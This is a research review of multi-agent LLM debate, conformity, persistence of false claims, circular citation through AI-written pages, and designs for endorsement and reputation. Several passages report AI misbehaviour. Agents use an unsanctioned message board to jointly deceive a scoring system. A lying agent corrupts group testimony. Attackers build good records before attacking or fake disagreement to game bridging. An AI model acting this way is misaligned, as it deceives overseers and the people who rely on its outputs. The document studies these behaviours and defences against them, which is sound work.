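Majorities are usually right, but *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and Chen, 2026) found that the minority held the right answer in about one in four split debates among three different models. If a correct minority switches to the majority's answer before the final vote, the vote count won't show that any model ever had the right answer.

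### The martingale argument

Debate can also be neutral on average. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain assumptions it does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. Their model assumes that:

- Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight.
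- After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.
- All agents start with the same weights and see all the answers.

Suppose the weights add up to W and the right answer has a share p of them. If n agents answer, an average of n × p will be right. The new expected share is then

(W × p + n × p) ÷ (W + n) = p

The agents add right and wrong answers in the same proportion that they already believe them, as in the Pólya urn.

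For example, three agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is 60% confident in the right answer. The table shows what can happen in the first round. The last two columns use a changed rule, in which either right or wrong answers count double.

| Agents that answer correctly | Chance | New belief, all answers count equally | Right answers count double | Wrong answers count double |
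|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% | 70.0% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% | 81.8% | 75.0% |
| Average | | 60% | 66% | 53% |

With equal counting, the second round doesn't change the average either. A group that reached 75% now has weights of 6 and 2. On average, 2.25 of its three agents will answer correctly, so its expected belief is 8.25 ÷ 11 = 75%. Across all groups the average is still 60% after two rounds, but individual groups now range from 27% to 82%. The accuracy of a majority vote has fallen slightly, from 64.8% before the discussion to 63.9%, because agents that have seen the same answers are more likely to err together.

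### How well the theory fits

Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote without debate was right 76.9% of the time on average, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

For Qwen, the whole gap comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99% and that form of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still led when arithmetic was excluded.

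The agents' mean accuracy stayed roughly flat over five rounds of debate on most benchmarks, as the theory predicts, but Qwen fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. Accuracy also seems to have dropped sharply before it leveled off. A single Qwen agent answered 81% of the arithmetic questions correctly, while the five agents averaged 54% in the first round of debate. A neutral process would not produce such a drop, so on this task the agents did something worse than count answers.

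### What breaks the martingale

The theorem no longer applies if agents can recognise a right answer. An agent that can check a proof or run code has reason to give more weight to an answer that passes, even if only one peer proposed it. In the example, if agents count right answers double, their average belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 66% in one round. If wrong answers are more persuasive, that belief falls instead.

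Choi and colleagues simulated a perfect checker by preventing any agent that had given the right answer from changing it. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% in an ordinary debate. The method needs the answer key, so it only shows how much such a checker could help.

Weaker signals can also help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected correctness rises when agents give more weight to confident peers, provided that confidence tracks correctness. More varied initial answers improve only the starting point. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the helpful signal comes from training agents to criticise answers in a way that favours the truth.

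Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, state a general condition. Extra evidence moves a group towards the truth only if the right answer receives a larger share of that evidence than the share of belief it already has. They also break down the difference between debate and an initial vote:

gain = errors of the vote that debate corrects − right votes that debate spoils

The corrected errors include cases where some agent had the right answer from the start and cases where it first appeared during the debate.

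### Experiments in which debate helped

Zhao and colleagues compared a vote of 20 samples with a debate among four agents. Average accuracy was higher with debate, rising from 71.6% to 74.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 58.2% to 60.1% for OLMo-3-7B. Most of Qwen's gain came from a single subject with 60 questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without that subject, Qwen's average gain would be 0.8 points.

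Two further tests are more convincing. The first applied the same procedure for choosing a final answer before and after discussion. The procedure gave 76.5% on the initial answers and 78.5% after three rounds, so discussion itself added about two points.

The other test checked whether the agents responded to reasoning or just to support from peers. The researchers took correct and incorrect arguments of equal length and removed every mention of the answer. On both datasets, both models favoured the right answer more after reading the correct arguments than after reading the incorrect ones. Conformity can't easily explain this, because the arguments didn't name an answer to conform to. Three short messages supporting the right answer also raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, but an agent that follows any majority would respond to those too.

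Debate can make agents abandon right answers even when it raises the group's accuracy. In one group of four Qwen agents, at least one had the right answer on 84.0% of the questions before discussion, and a majority vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. By then, whenever the majority was wrong, no agent had the right answer, so an auditor could no longer use disagreement to detect the remaining errors. With OLMo, debate did worse than voting on a set of mathematics problems.

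Discussion helps most when agents have different evidence. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of one model different parts of a story about an object that people move from place to place, so no agent saw every move. Before the agents talked, none of the groups had a majority for the right final location. After they exchanged testimony and discussed it for three rounds, 72.5% did. The test used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, with 120 stories for each. Copies of one model can therefore be useful as separate witnesses if they have seen different things.

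The same dependence on testimony makes such groups vulnerable. When an agent that had seen the final move lied about it, the share of groups whose majority was correct fell to 14.2%. In about half of the failures, the majority chose the false location, and the rest ended without a consensus. The liar also withheld true evidence, which may account for part of the fall.

### Agreement, persistence and entrenchment

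Agreement means only that agents end up giving the same answer. An error persists if agents keep it after whoever pushed it stops. It is entrenched if it also survives correction because the endorsements behind it outweigh or suppress the correction. The tests with simulated peers end soon after the peers have spoken, so they show only agreement.

A Halloween simulation in Cognizant AI Lab's *Trick, Treat, or Trust?* (2026) illustrates the difference, though only as an anecdote from one run with one model. Sixteen copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played villagers and monsters. One announced that dawn had broken, and others agreed and said farewell, although nothing in the simulated world had signalled a sunrise. In another episode, a villager publicly withdrew an accusation against a mummy, but a second villager kept the mummy on a list of refused visitors. This doesn't show entrenchment, because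 it's unclear whether the second villager had seen the correction.

Agents have also coordinated harmful behaviour outside such games. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board and worked together to deceive a scoring system. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the August report on the incident by the evaluator METR.

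### Opinions that outlast the push

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested persistence with groups of 50 agents and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose one of the two. It had no memory of earlier steps. Across nine models, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

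P = ½ × [tanh(β × (m + h)) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

When β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent facing an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 8% of the time. A large group can therefore settle with about 94% of its members holding the second opinion, even though each would tend to choose the first if the group were evenly split. At β = 2, this can happen only if h is below about 0.27.

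In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents that always supported "biological sex classification" joined a group that favoured "gender self-identification". The group switched to their opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the model's own leaning was too strong. A group of Gemma 3 27B agents could become trapped on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The share was about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model, both running with little or no reasoning.

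This is clear evidence of persistence, but not of entrenched factual error. Most of the pairs have no correct answer, and De Marzo and colleagues gave the agents only one another's opinions, with no correction to accept or reject.

### False claims that outlast their source

Factual errors can persist too. When Yan and colleagues removed the lying agent from some of their groups, honest agents continued to pass on its false testimony.

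*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether discussion entrenches errors. The researchers invented 540 false claims, ranging from plausible to impossible, and had some agents promote them in messages and articles on a simulated web. Honest agents kept private memories and could search that web, and they published supporting articles when they accepted a claim. In the worst case, 96.0% of honest agents accepted the claims. After the promoters stopped, acceptance barely declined.

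Targeted corrections cut acceptance of the false claims from 84.4% to 27.8%, but no intervention eliminated it. It is less clear that endorsements were the reason some agents still accepted the claims. The promoters' articles were still online after they stopped promoting the claims, and acceptance was high even in versions where honest agents never published anything. Old articles and private memories might have been enough to sustain it.

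Researchers could isolate the effect of endorsements by comparing two groups of agents that accept the same false claim equally often, one after seeing many peers endorse it and the other after reading it without endorsements. Both groups would then receive the same correction. If the error persisted more often in the group that saw endorsements, that would be evidence that endorsements entrench errors.

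## Tracing citations back to AI-written sources

In Yu and colleagues' simulated web, old articles may have kept false claims alive after their promoters stopped. On the real web, people and models also write new pages from old ones, so one false statement can acquire many apparent sources. This can happen in four steps:

1. A model writes a false statement.
2. A website publishes it, often without mentioning that a model wrote it.
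3. A second system, such as an AI search engine, retrieves the page, repeats the statement and cites the page.
4. A reader takes the citation as independent support and repeats the statement on another page, which other systems can then retrieve.

This is circular citation, in which a claim's apparent confirmations all derive from the claim itself. Every system after the first may quote its source accurately, so checking that each cited page contains the statement won't reveal the problem.

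### Counting origins instead of pages

Suppose an AI search engine tells a user that a town's footbridge opened in 1911 and cites five pages. An auditor finds out when each page first gave the date and where the date came from.

| Page | First gave the date | Where the date came from |
|---|---|---|
| A, AI-written encyclopedia | 3 March | No source |
| B, travel blog | 10 March | A |
| C, local news site | 20 March | B |
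| D, hotel website | 2 April | An AI search answer that cited A |
| E, AI-written history page | 9 April | C and D |

All five lead back to A, so the date has one origin. If the five pages were independent sources, each with the likelihood ratio of 4 used earlier, they would turn even odds into 1,024:1, or 99.9% confidence. One origin gives only 4:1, or 80%, and less if the model that wrote A was guessing. If C's reporter had also looked up the date in the town's records, there would be two origins and the odds would be 16:1.

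Suppose the encyclopedia adds C as its source in May. Every page then has a source, and none looks like the origin. The pages' publication dates show that the sourcing is circular, because A gave the date in question before C existed. Archived copies are the best evidence of this order, since a site can change the publication date it displays.

Many pages don't name their sources. A shared misspelling or unusual phrase suggests copying, but the lack of either doesn't prove that the pages are independent. If the auditor can't find out where two of the five pages got the date, they can only report a range of one to three origins. Provenance records, which document what each text was made from, would make sources easier to trace.

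### How often AI search cites AI-written pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it flagged about 16% of them. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

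The true share may be higher, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. It correctly identified 200 human-written texts from before 2022. Readers would have trouble spotting AI-written pages. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages and found none that disclosed AI's help in writing them.

The study did not check whether these AI-written pages were accurate, so it shows that the third step of the loop is common but not how often the cited statement is false.

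### Grokipedia as a source

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), xAI's model Grok writes the articles and assembles their citations, while readers can only suggest corrections.

In January 2026, The Guardian tested whether models from companies other than xAI relied on Grokipedia. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* reports that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in its answers to more than a dozen questions. In one answer, it repeated debunked claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans's work as an expert witness in David Irving's trial. GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, but not when asked to repeat well-known misinformation, such as false claims about the January 6 insurrection. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia, on topics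 such as Scottish ales. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of sources and shows users which ones it used.

The Evans answer is a documented case of a false claim passing from one company's model to another's through a published page. But others had already debunked the claim, so Grokipedia may have repeated an older error instead of introducing a new one.

A handful of test questions is too small a sample to show how common such citations are. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports larger counts, which analytics firms gave to The Verge. Ahrefs found Grokipedia in about 263,000 of ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts (1.9%), compared with about 2.9 million citations of English Wikipedia. It found only two citations of Grokipedia by Perplexity. Profound estimated that Grokipedia received 0.01–0.02% of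 ChatGPT's citations each day. This is a share of citations rather than answers, and one answer can cite many pages. But even at 15 citations per answer, Ahrefs' figure would imply about 0.13% of citations, at least six times Profound's estimate. The firms probably used different prompts, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for ordinary users.

In October 2026, Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gave newer Ahrefs counts of 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. Grokipedia had gone from about one citation for every 11 of Wikipedia's to one for every 70, although the later count may cover different platforms and prompts.

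A claim cited to both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may still come from a single source. Grokipedia adapted some of its articles from Wikipedia, and *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that the two encyclopedias shared 57 of their 100 most-cited domains. It also found that Grokipedia used a lower share of reliable sources than Wikipedia.

Someone who traces an error to Grokipedia may be unable to get it corrected there. A Lawfare investigation, reported by Techdirt in August 2026, found that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing suggested edits in April. Lawfare had submitted a simple update saying that SpaceX had launched its initial public offering, but the edit remained "in review".

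### What happens when generated articles return

In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) tested whether feeding models' articles back to them helps an error survive. Four models wrote short articles about 12 facts over five rounds. Each writer received 12 texts. Six always gave a false version of the fact, and two always gave the correct one. From the third round, two more texts were either articles the same model had written in the previous round or outside texts of matching length.

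| Articles in the final round | With outside texts | With returned articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 of 96 | 92 of 96 |
| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 of 96 | 74 of 96 |
| Endorse it | 22 of 96 | 14 of 96 |

Returned articles made the false claim slightly more common but writers less willing to endorse it. For example, articles about a NASA briefing in Washington still mentioned that most community posts placed it in Houston. An auditor who looks only for pages that assert a false claim will miss pages like these, even though later writers can still pick up the claim from them.

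The increase is weak evidence, because one model, Kimi K2.6, accounts for six of the seven additional articles. The other three models already included the false claim in 68 of the 72 articles they wrote without any returned text, so their total could not rise much. Writers also received three times as many false texts as correct ones, a worse ratio than they would find for most subjects on the web.

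Liu then removed the false detail from returned articles where this was possible without changing anything else. The number of new articles that contained the claim without rejecting it hardly changed. Across the 12 facts, it was 35 and 36 of 48 with the detail left in, and 36 of 48 both times with it removed. The outside texts still contained the false version, so the writers could pick it up again. Correcting one page may therefore achieve little while other copies remain available.

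### Invented references that other papers cite

Models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Typing errors and gaps in the databases always make some titles impossible to find, so the researchers measured how much the share of missing titles had risen since before language models became common. By August 2025, the increase ranged from 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, a collection of biology preprints, to 1.91% in SSRN, a collection mainly for social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections studied would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

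Peer review removed few of the suspect references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that cited titles missing from the databases with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the suspect references were still there. Some of these may be real works that the databases lack, in which case there was no reason to remove them.

Citations in other papers then make the invented works look real. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries they couldn't link to any real publication. A careful author who looks up an invented reference may therefore find an entry and conclude that the work exists.

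Their own test has the same weakness. It accepts any title that has several citations on Google Scholar, so an invented reference passes once enough papers cite it. The estimate of 147,000 could therefore leave out the most-cited invented references.

Several papers may share an invented reference because they copied it from one another, or because copies of one model invented the same title for different authors. In either case, the number of papers citing the work is no evidence that it exists. The reliable check is to open the work and read the relevant passage, which also catches citations of real papers that don't support the claim.

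### How few domains supply AI search

A false page can do more damage if many answers rely on it. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison with ordinary search. It covers 55,936 queries run in summer 2025 on six AI search engines and on Google and Bing. All six AI engines had lower Gini coefficients than the two ordinary ones, so they spread their citations somewhat more evenly across domains. Of all the domains found, 37% appeared only in AI search and 38% appeared in both.

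But each user of AI search saw fewer sources. The average AI answer cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 domains, while an ordinary results page listed 10.3 pages from 7.3 domains. The small number of citations may also partly explain the lower Gini coefficients. An engine that cites few pages has fewer chances to repeat a domain, so its citations can look more evenly spread even if it selects domains the same way as an engine that cites more. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of citations from each engine.

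Later measurements vary widely.

| Source | What it covers | Gini coefficient for domains |
|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Four engines; politics, health and environment | 0.49 (Copilot) to 0.65 (ChatGPT) |
| *Don't Measure Once* (2026) | Four engines; commercial topics, January–March 2026 | 0.67 (Perplexity) to 0.78 (Google AI Mode) |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) | AI overviews in Chinese and English | 0.46 (Google, English) to 0.90 (Baidu, Chinese) |

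The leading domain supplied 27.1% of sources on Baidu, compared with 5.5% on Google in English. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the top 25 of 7,675 domains received 23.8% of all citations. Those 25 domains accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written pages, so an auditor who checks only them would miss nearly all such pages.

Citations can be concentrated across thousands of answers even when they are varied within each one. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), 95.3% of queries had no single domain that supplied 30% or more of the citations. Concentrated answers were more common for factual questions, such as requests for a company's telephone number. A single official source may be best for such questions.

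Asking a second engine helps only if it uses different sources. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their ten most-cited domains, although most engines also cited many domains that the others rarely used. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared answers about popular and niche entities, including products, and found that AI engines relied on concentrated, shared sources for the niche ones. Several engines may therefore repeat the same page on obscure subjects, where few people would notice an error.

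AI search doesn't consistently choose better or worse sources than ordinary search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the domains cited in Google's AI summaries were more credible than those on the first page of results, and that nearly 30% of the cited domains didn't appear on that page. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that the summaries cited commercial health publishers more often than ordinary results did, and cited universities and government health services less often.

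### Models' preference for highly cited papers

Models can also concentrate attention when they choose which papers to cite. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) asked models to supply references from memory for machine-learning papers published after GPT-4's training data ended. The models' choices resembled those of human authors but favoured highly cited papers more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for publication year and venue.

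Newer models have a similar preference for highly cited works. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and counted only references to real works. Their median citation count ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, compared with field medians of 50 to 100. Part of the gap may arise because models are more likely to recall famous titles correctly, and a reference with a garbled title doesn't count as a real work.

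In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which papers models cite when they don't have to recall them from memory. They repeatedly showed 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 30 papers drawn at random from a set of 120, and let them cite at most ten. The papers had real titles and abstracts but made-up author names, and no citation counts. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23.3–30.2% of the citations, compared with 15.6% if models had chosen at random. The researchers retested one model with reworded abstracts and its choices hardly changed, so it was responding to the papers' content and not to familiar phrases.

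The models also largely preferred the same papers. Their preferences correlated at 0.77–0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63–0.70 between models from different companies. Even the best mixture of models kept about 55% of the average model's excess concentration, so a literature review that combines models from three companies will still tend to leave out the same papers.

Eight human experts did the same task, and their combined choices were almost exactly as spread out as random ones. This suggests that the papers the models preferred were not obviously the most relevant. The comparison is limited because one expert did most of the work and all the papers came from one narrow field.

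The researchers then added AI-written papers for 11 rounds, until only 120 of the 1,440 papers were real. The real papers made up 8.3% of the collection but received 15.6% of the citations, so the eight models in this test did not favour AI-written papers over real ones, unlike the models in Laurito and colleagues' study of AI-written text. Most citations still went to AI-written papers because there were so many of them.

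### Training as the slow version of the loop

Retrieval can return a false page to a model within minutes. False pages can also reach models through training, over months or years, when developers train new models on web pages that earlier models wrote. The error is then harder to trace, because a model that answers from memory may cite nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that 38% of Gemini's answers and 82% of Grok's cited no websites. Correcting the original page also doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

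The best-known warning about this loop concerns a different harm, called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the output later became repetitive or nonsensical. When they kept 10% of the original data in every round, a small language model deteriorated only slightly.

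Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away old data. In a simple linear model, they proved that the error added by training grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replace the last. If all earlier data are kept, the total is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error in the first round. Their experiments with language and image models also showed that keeping the data prevented collapse.

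Later in 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether errors grow without limit rather than whether more data still helps.

These results don't show whether a particular false claim will survive. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pages give the wrong date for the footbridge. A model learns from them and writes 1,000 new pages, each with a 30% chance of giving the wrong date. Each later model learns only from the previous model's pages and repeats their mix of dates in the same way. The share of wrong pages will drift by chance until all the pages give the same date, which will be the wrong one 30% of the time. If the models instead favour whichever date is more common, the wrong one will probably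 disappear sooner.

If developers keep the original 1,000 pages, both dates remain in the data, which preserves the variety but also the error. Researchers have to follow a false claim from one model to the next to find out whether it survives training, because measuring how varied or fluent the models' text is won't reveal this.

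## Designing endorsement so that errors can be corrected

A designer can't prevent every wrong endorsement, but can make sure that someone can find the mistakes and that endorsements don't outvote the corrections. Rules about how agents vote come first, because once agents have copied one another's judgments, no later calculation can recover what each would have concluded on its own.

### Collecting judgments before agents see one another's

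Each agent should give its verdict and reasons before it sees anyone else's, and the system should store both where no agent can edit them. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, show that even one visible vote can sway a model. They asked 23 open-weight models questions alone, then again after telling them that other models had chosen a particular wrong answer. With one wrong peer, the models switched 11.2% of their right answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 42.5% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts from memory. With four unanimous wrong peers, they switched 22.8% and 71.0%. Lucky guesses explain part of this, but four wrong peers also made the models switch 14.7% of the right MMLU answers they had kept after seeing one.

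Open discussion also favours persuasive models. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found that influence within a pair of models tends to run one way. For example, Qwen-72B moved Llama-70B more than Llama-70B moved it. A panel whose models talk before voting may therefore record one model's opinion several times.

If a discussion follows, blind voting requires little more than an extra call to each agent. It fails if agents can read one another's verdicts in a shared file or memory, and it can't remove shared blind spots.

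### Why telling agents to stand firm can backfire

Designers who want agents to discuss a question often instruct them to resist the group. Reid and colleagues recommend three measures for this purpose: adding a dissenting peer, condensing the discussion so that the majority's answer appears less often, and asking each agent to reconsider its position. Hussain and Nielbo tested versions of all three and three other methods. They measured resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when all its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when all its peers are right.

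The table shows the changes on MMLU in percentage points. For five equally accurate agents that split four to one, the last column shows how often the majority would have to be wrong before the method improved the lone agent's accuracy.

| Method | Resistance | Receptivity | Majorities that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenting peer with another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% |
| Condensed discussion | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% |
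| Confident persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
| Reconsidering its position | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
| Changing its answer only for a stated reason | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |
| Reasoning before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | – |

The first five methods make a model less likely to change its answer when peers disagree, but no better at telling which peers are right. If majorities on a panel are usually right, all five would lower the lone agent's accuracy. They make sense mainly where an attacker may control most of the peers.

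Reasoning before answering is different because it can give the model evidence of its own. Its gains across all of MMLU were not statistically significant. Resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics, but neither changed significantly on subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which weakens the result, although a rater who knew only the criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. They expect looking up a document or running a tool to help more, but have not tested this.

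The peers in these tests were scripted and each method ran for only one round, so longer discussions might give different results. For now, designers do better to give agents a way to check answers than to tell them to be firm.

### Capping the votes of copies

A cap limits how much weight copies of one model can have together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, limit a group of m copies with equal weights to

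1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1)

times the weight of one copy. Three copies therefore count as at most 1.11 votes and nine as 1.3. Suppose five copies of model A approve a patch, while two copies each of models B and C reject it. A plain count approves it by five votes to four. With the cap, A has 1.19 votes and the other two models have 2.12 between them, so the panel rejects it.

The researchers chose the value 0.15 rather than measuring it. The formula also has no upper limit, so 10,000 copies would count as almost 16 votes. If a designer has measured how correlated the copies' errors are, the effective number of votes is a better cap. A cap for a whole model family works the same way but should be looser, because different models from one developer share fewer errors than copies of one model do.

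Caps require knowing which model each agent runs on. MiniRep assumes that a register provides this information, but an agent's owner could lie about it. A cap can also discard good evidence if copies of a model have seen different things. If three copies each test a patch on a different operating system, the cap should apply to their opinions of the code but not to their three test results.

### Choosing endorsers that fail on different questions

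When a designer can choose the endorsers, a slightly less accurate one may be more useful. Suppose the first judge is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and the system accepts an answer only if a second judge agrees.

| Second judge | Error rate | Error correlation with the first | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 20% | 0.6 | 13.6% | 13% |
| Different model | 25% | 0.1 | 6.7% | 32% |

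The less accurate judge lets through half as many wrong answers, but more than twice as many questions need further work. It therefore suits tasks where a wrong approval does much more harm than a delay.

Designers should measure how correlated the judges' errors are on questions like those the panel will face, because Kohli's panel showed that the developer's name is a poor guide to this correlation. Aggregation that accounts for the correlation can recover some of the accuracy lost to shared errors, but only a judge with different errors or new evidence adds information that the panel lacks.

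### Whether bridging would work among models

Bridging gives more weight to agreement between raters who usually disagree. The best-known example is X's Community Notes, in which users write notes on posts and rate one another's notes. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, X shows a note only if it has support from both camps. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the predicted rating of note n by user u:

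rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- i_u is how generous this rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is once the other terms have explained what they can.
- f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from the ratings.

A note qualifies when i_n is at least 0.40. Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and the two camps are at +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp finds note A helpful, but only 20% of the second camp do. If we ignore the small corrections the software makes, A's average across the two camps is 0.6, so its i_n is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and it does not qualify. Note B has 75% support in each camp, so its i_n is 0.45 and it qualifies. If the first camp is three times as large as the second, a plain count would rank A higher, with 80% support against B's 75%.

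Bridging works because each camp is likely to catch errors that favour the other. Models trained alike may have no such camps. If they all make the same mistake, f_n is close to zero and the software treats the mistake as a point of broad agreement. Bridging among models could therefore correct errors that divide them, such as favouritism towards their own vendor, but not errors they share. An operator could test whether bridging helps by checking whether the bridging score predicts right answers better than a plain average does.

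It is also easy to fake disagreement with models. An attacker could prompt copies of a model to take opposite sides on most questions, then have them agree on the one that matters. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X has extra defences, including a search for cliques of raters. Bridging also has the opposite weakness, since a few raters might block good notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates a minority of raters who deliberately mark helpful notes down.

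X lets AI systems write Community Notes, but people still rate every note. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with supporting 86% growth in the helpful notes that X shows widely. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) supports this division of labour, arguing that the system's legitimacy comes from the judgment of a varied human community.

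### Tying reputation to checked outcomes

Trusted seeds and payments make fake endorsements harder or more expensive, but neither shows whether an endorser was right. To find out, the system has to compare endorsements with later results, such as whether an approved patch broke anything.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record for each type of task. Each entry gives who did the task, how the result was checked, how strong that check was and when it happened. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success according to automated tests. Another has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but also 30 security audits with 85% success according to expert reviewers. A single score would probably send a new security audit to the first agent, while separate records favour the second.

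Each separate record also contains less data. With 30 audits, the second agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. New agents have no record, and agents may learn to pass the checks without doing the work well. Chishti and colleagues list both problems as unsolved, and they have not tested their proposal experimentally.

### When a good record misleads

An agent can behave well until its reputation is high enough to make an attack worthwhile. In an example from the MiniRep paper, ten agents look for the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the right answer, (3, −1), and three attackers with excellent records give (3, 1). If votes count in proportion to past performance, the attackers win once each has more than 2.33 times an honest agent's weight.

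MiniRep therefore examines the current answer before it uses the agent's history. It combines agreement between different models, a small verifier model's estimate of whether the answer is right, and signs of manipulation. A suspicious agent loses most of its influence for at least three tasks. An agent's score for recent quality also falls faster than it recovers. If an agent with a score of 0.9 gives an answer scored 0.3, its score drops to 0.72, and it needs about eight answers scored 0.9 to regain half of the loss.

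Zhang and colleagues compared this method with seven others, including EigenTrust and a plain majority vote. Three of the ten agents were malicious in the attacked runs. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Test | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
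| Emotions in text, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Emotions in text, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

On mathematics, MiniRep led by about 7.5 points with or without an attack. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from screening answers, which also helps against honest mistakes. Without an attack, simple majority voting was the best alternative on three of the four measures, so weighting agents by their past performance added little in these tests.

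The set-up favoured MiniRep in some ways. Its detector could flag at most 30% of the agents, exactly the share that was malicious, and the researchers had trained it on five of the seven attacks. MiniRep also did well against an attack the detector had not been trained on, scoring 69% in one mathematics test, compared with 54% for the best alternative. But the agents never debated, and each dataset had only 100 tasks.

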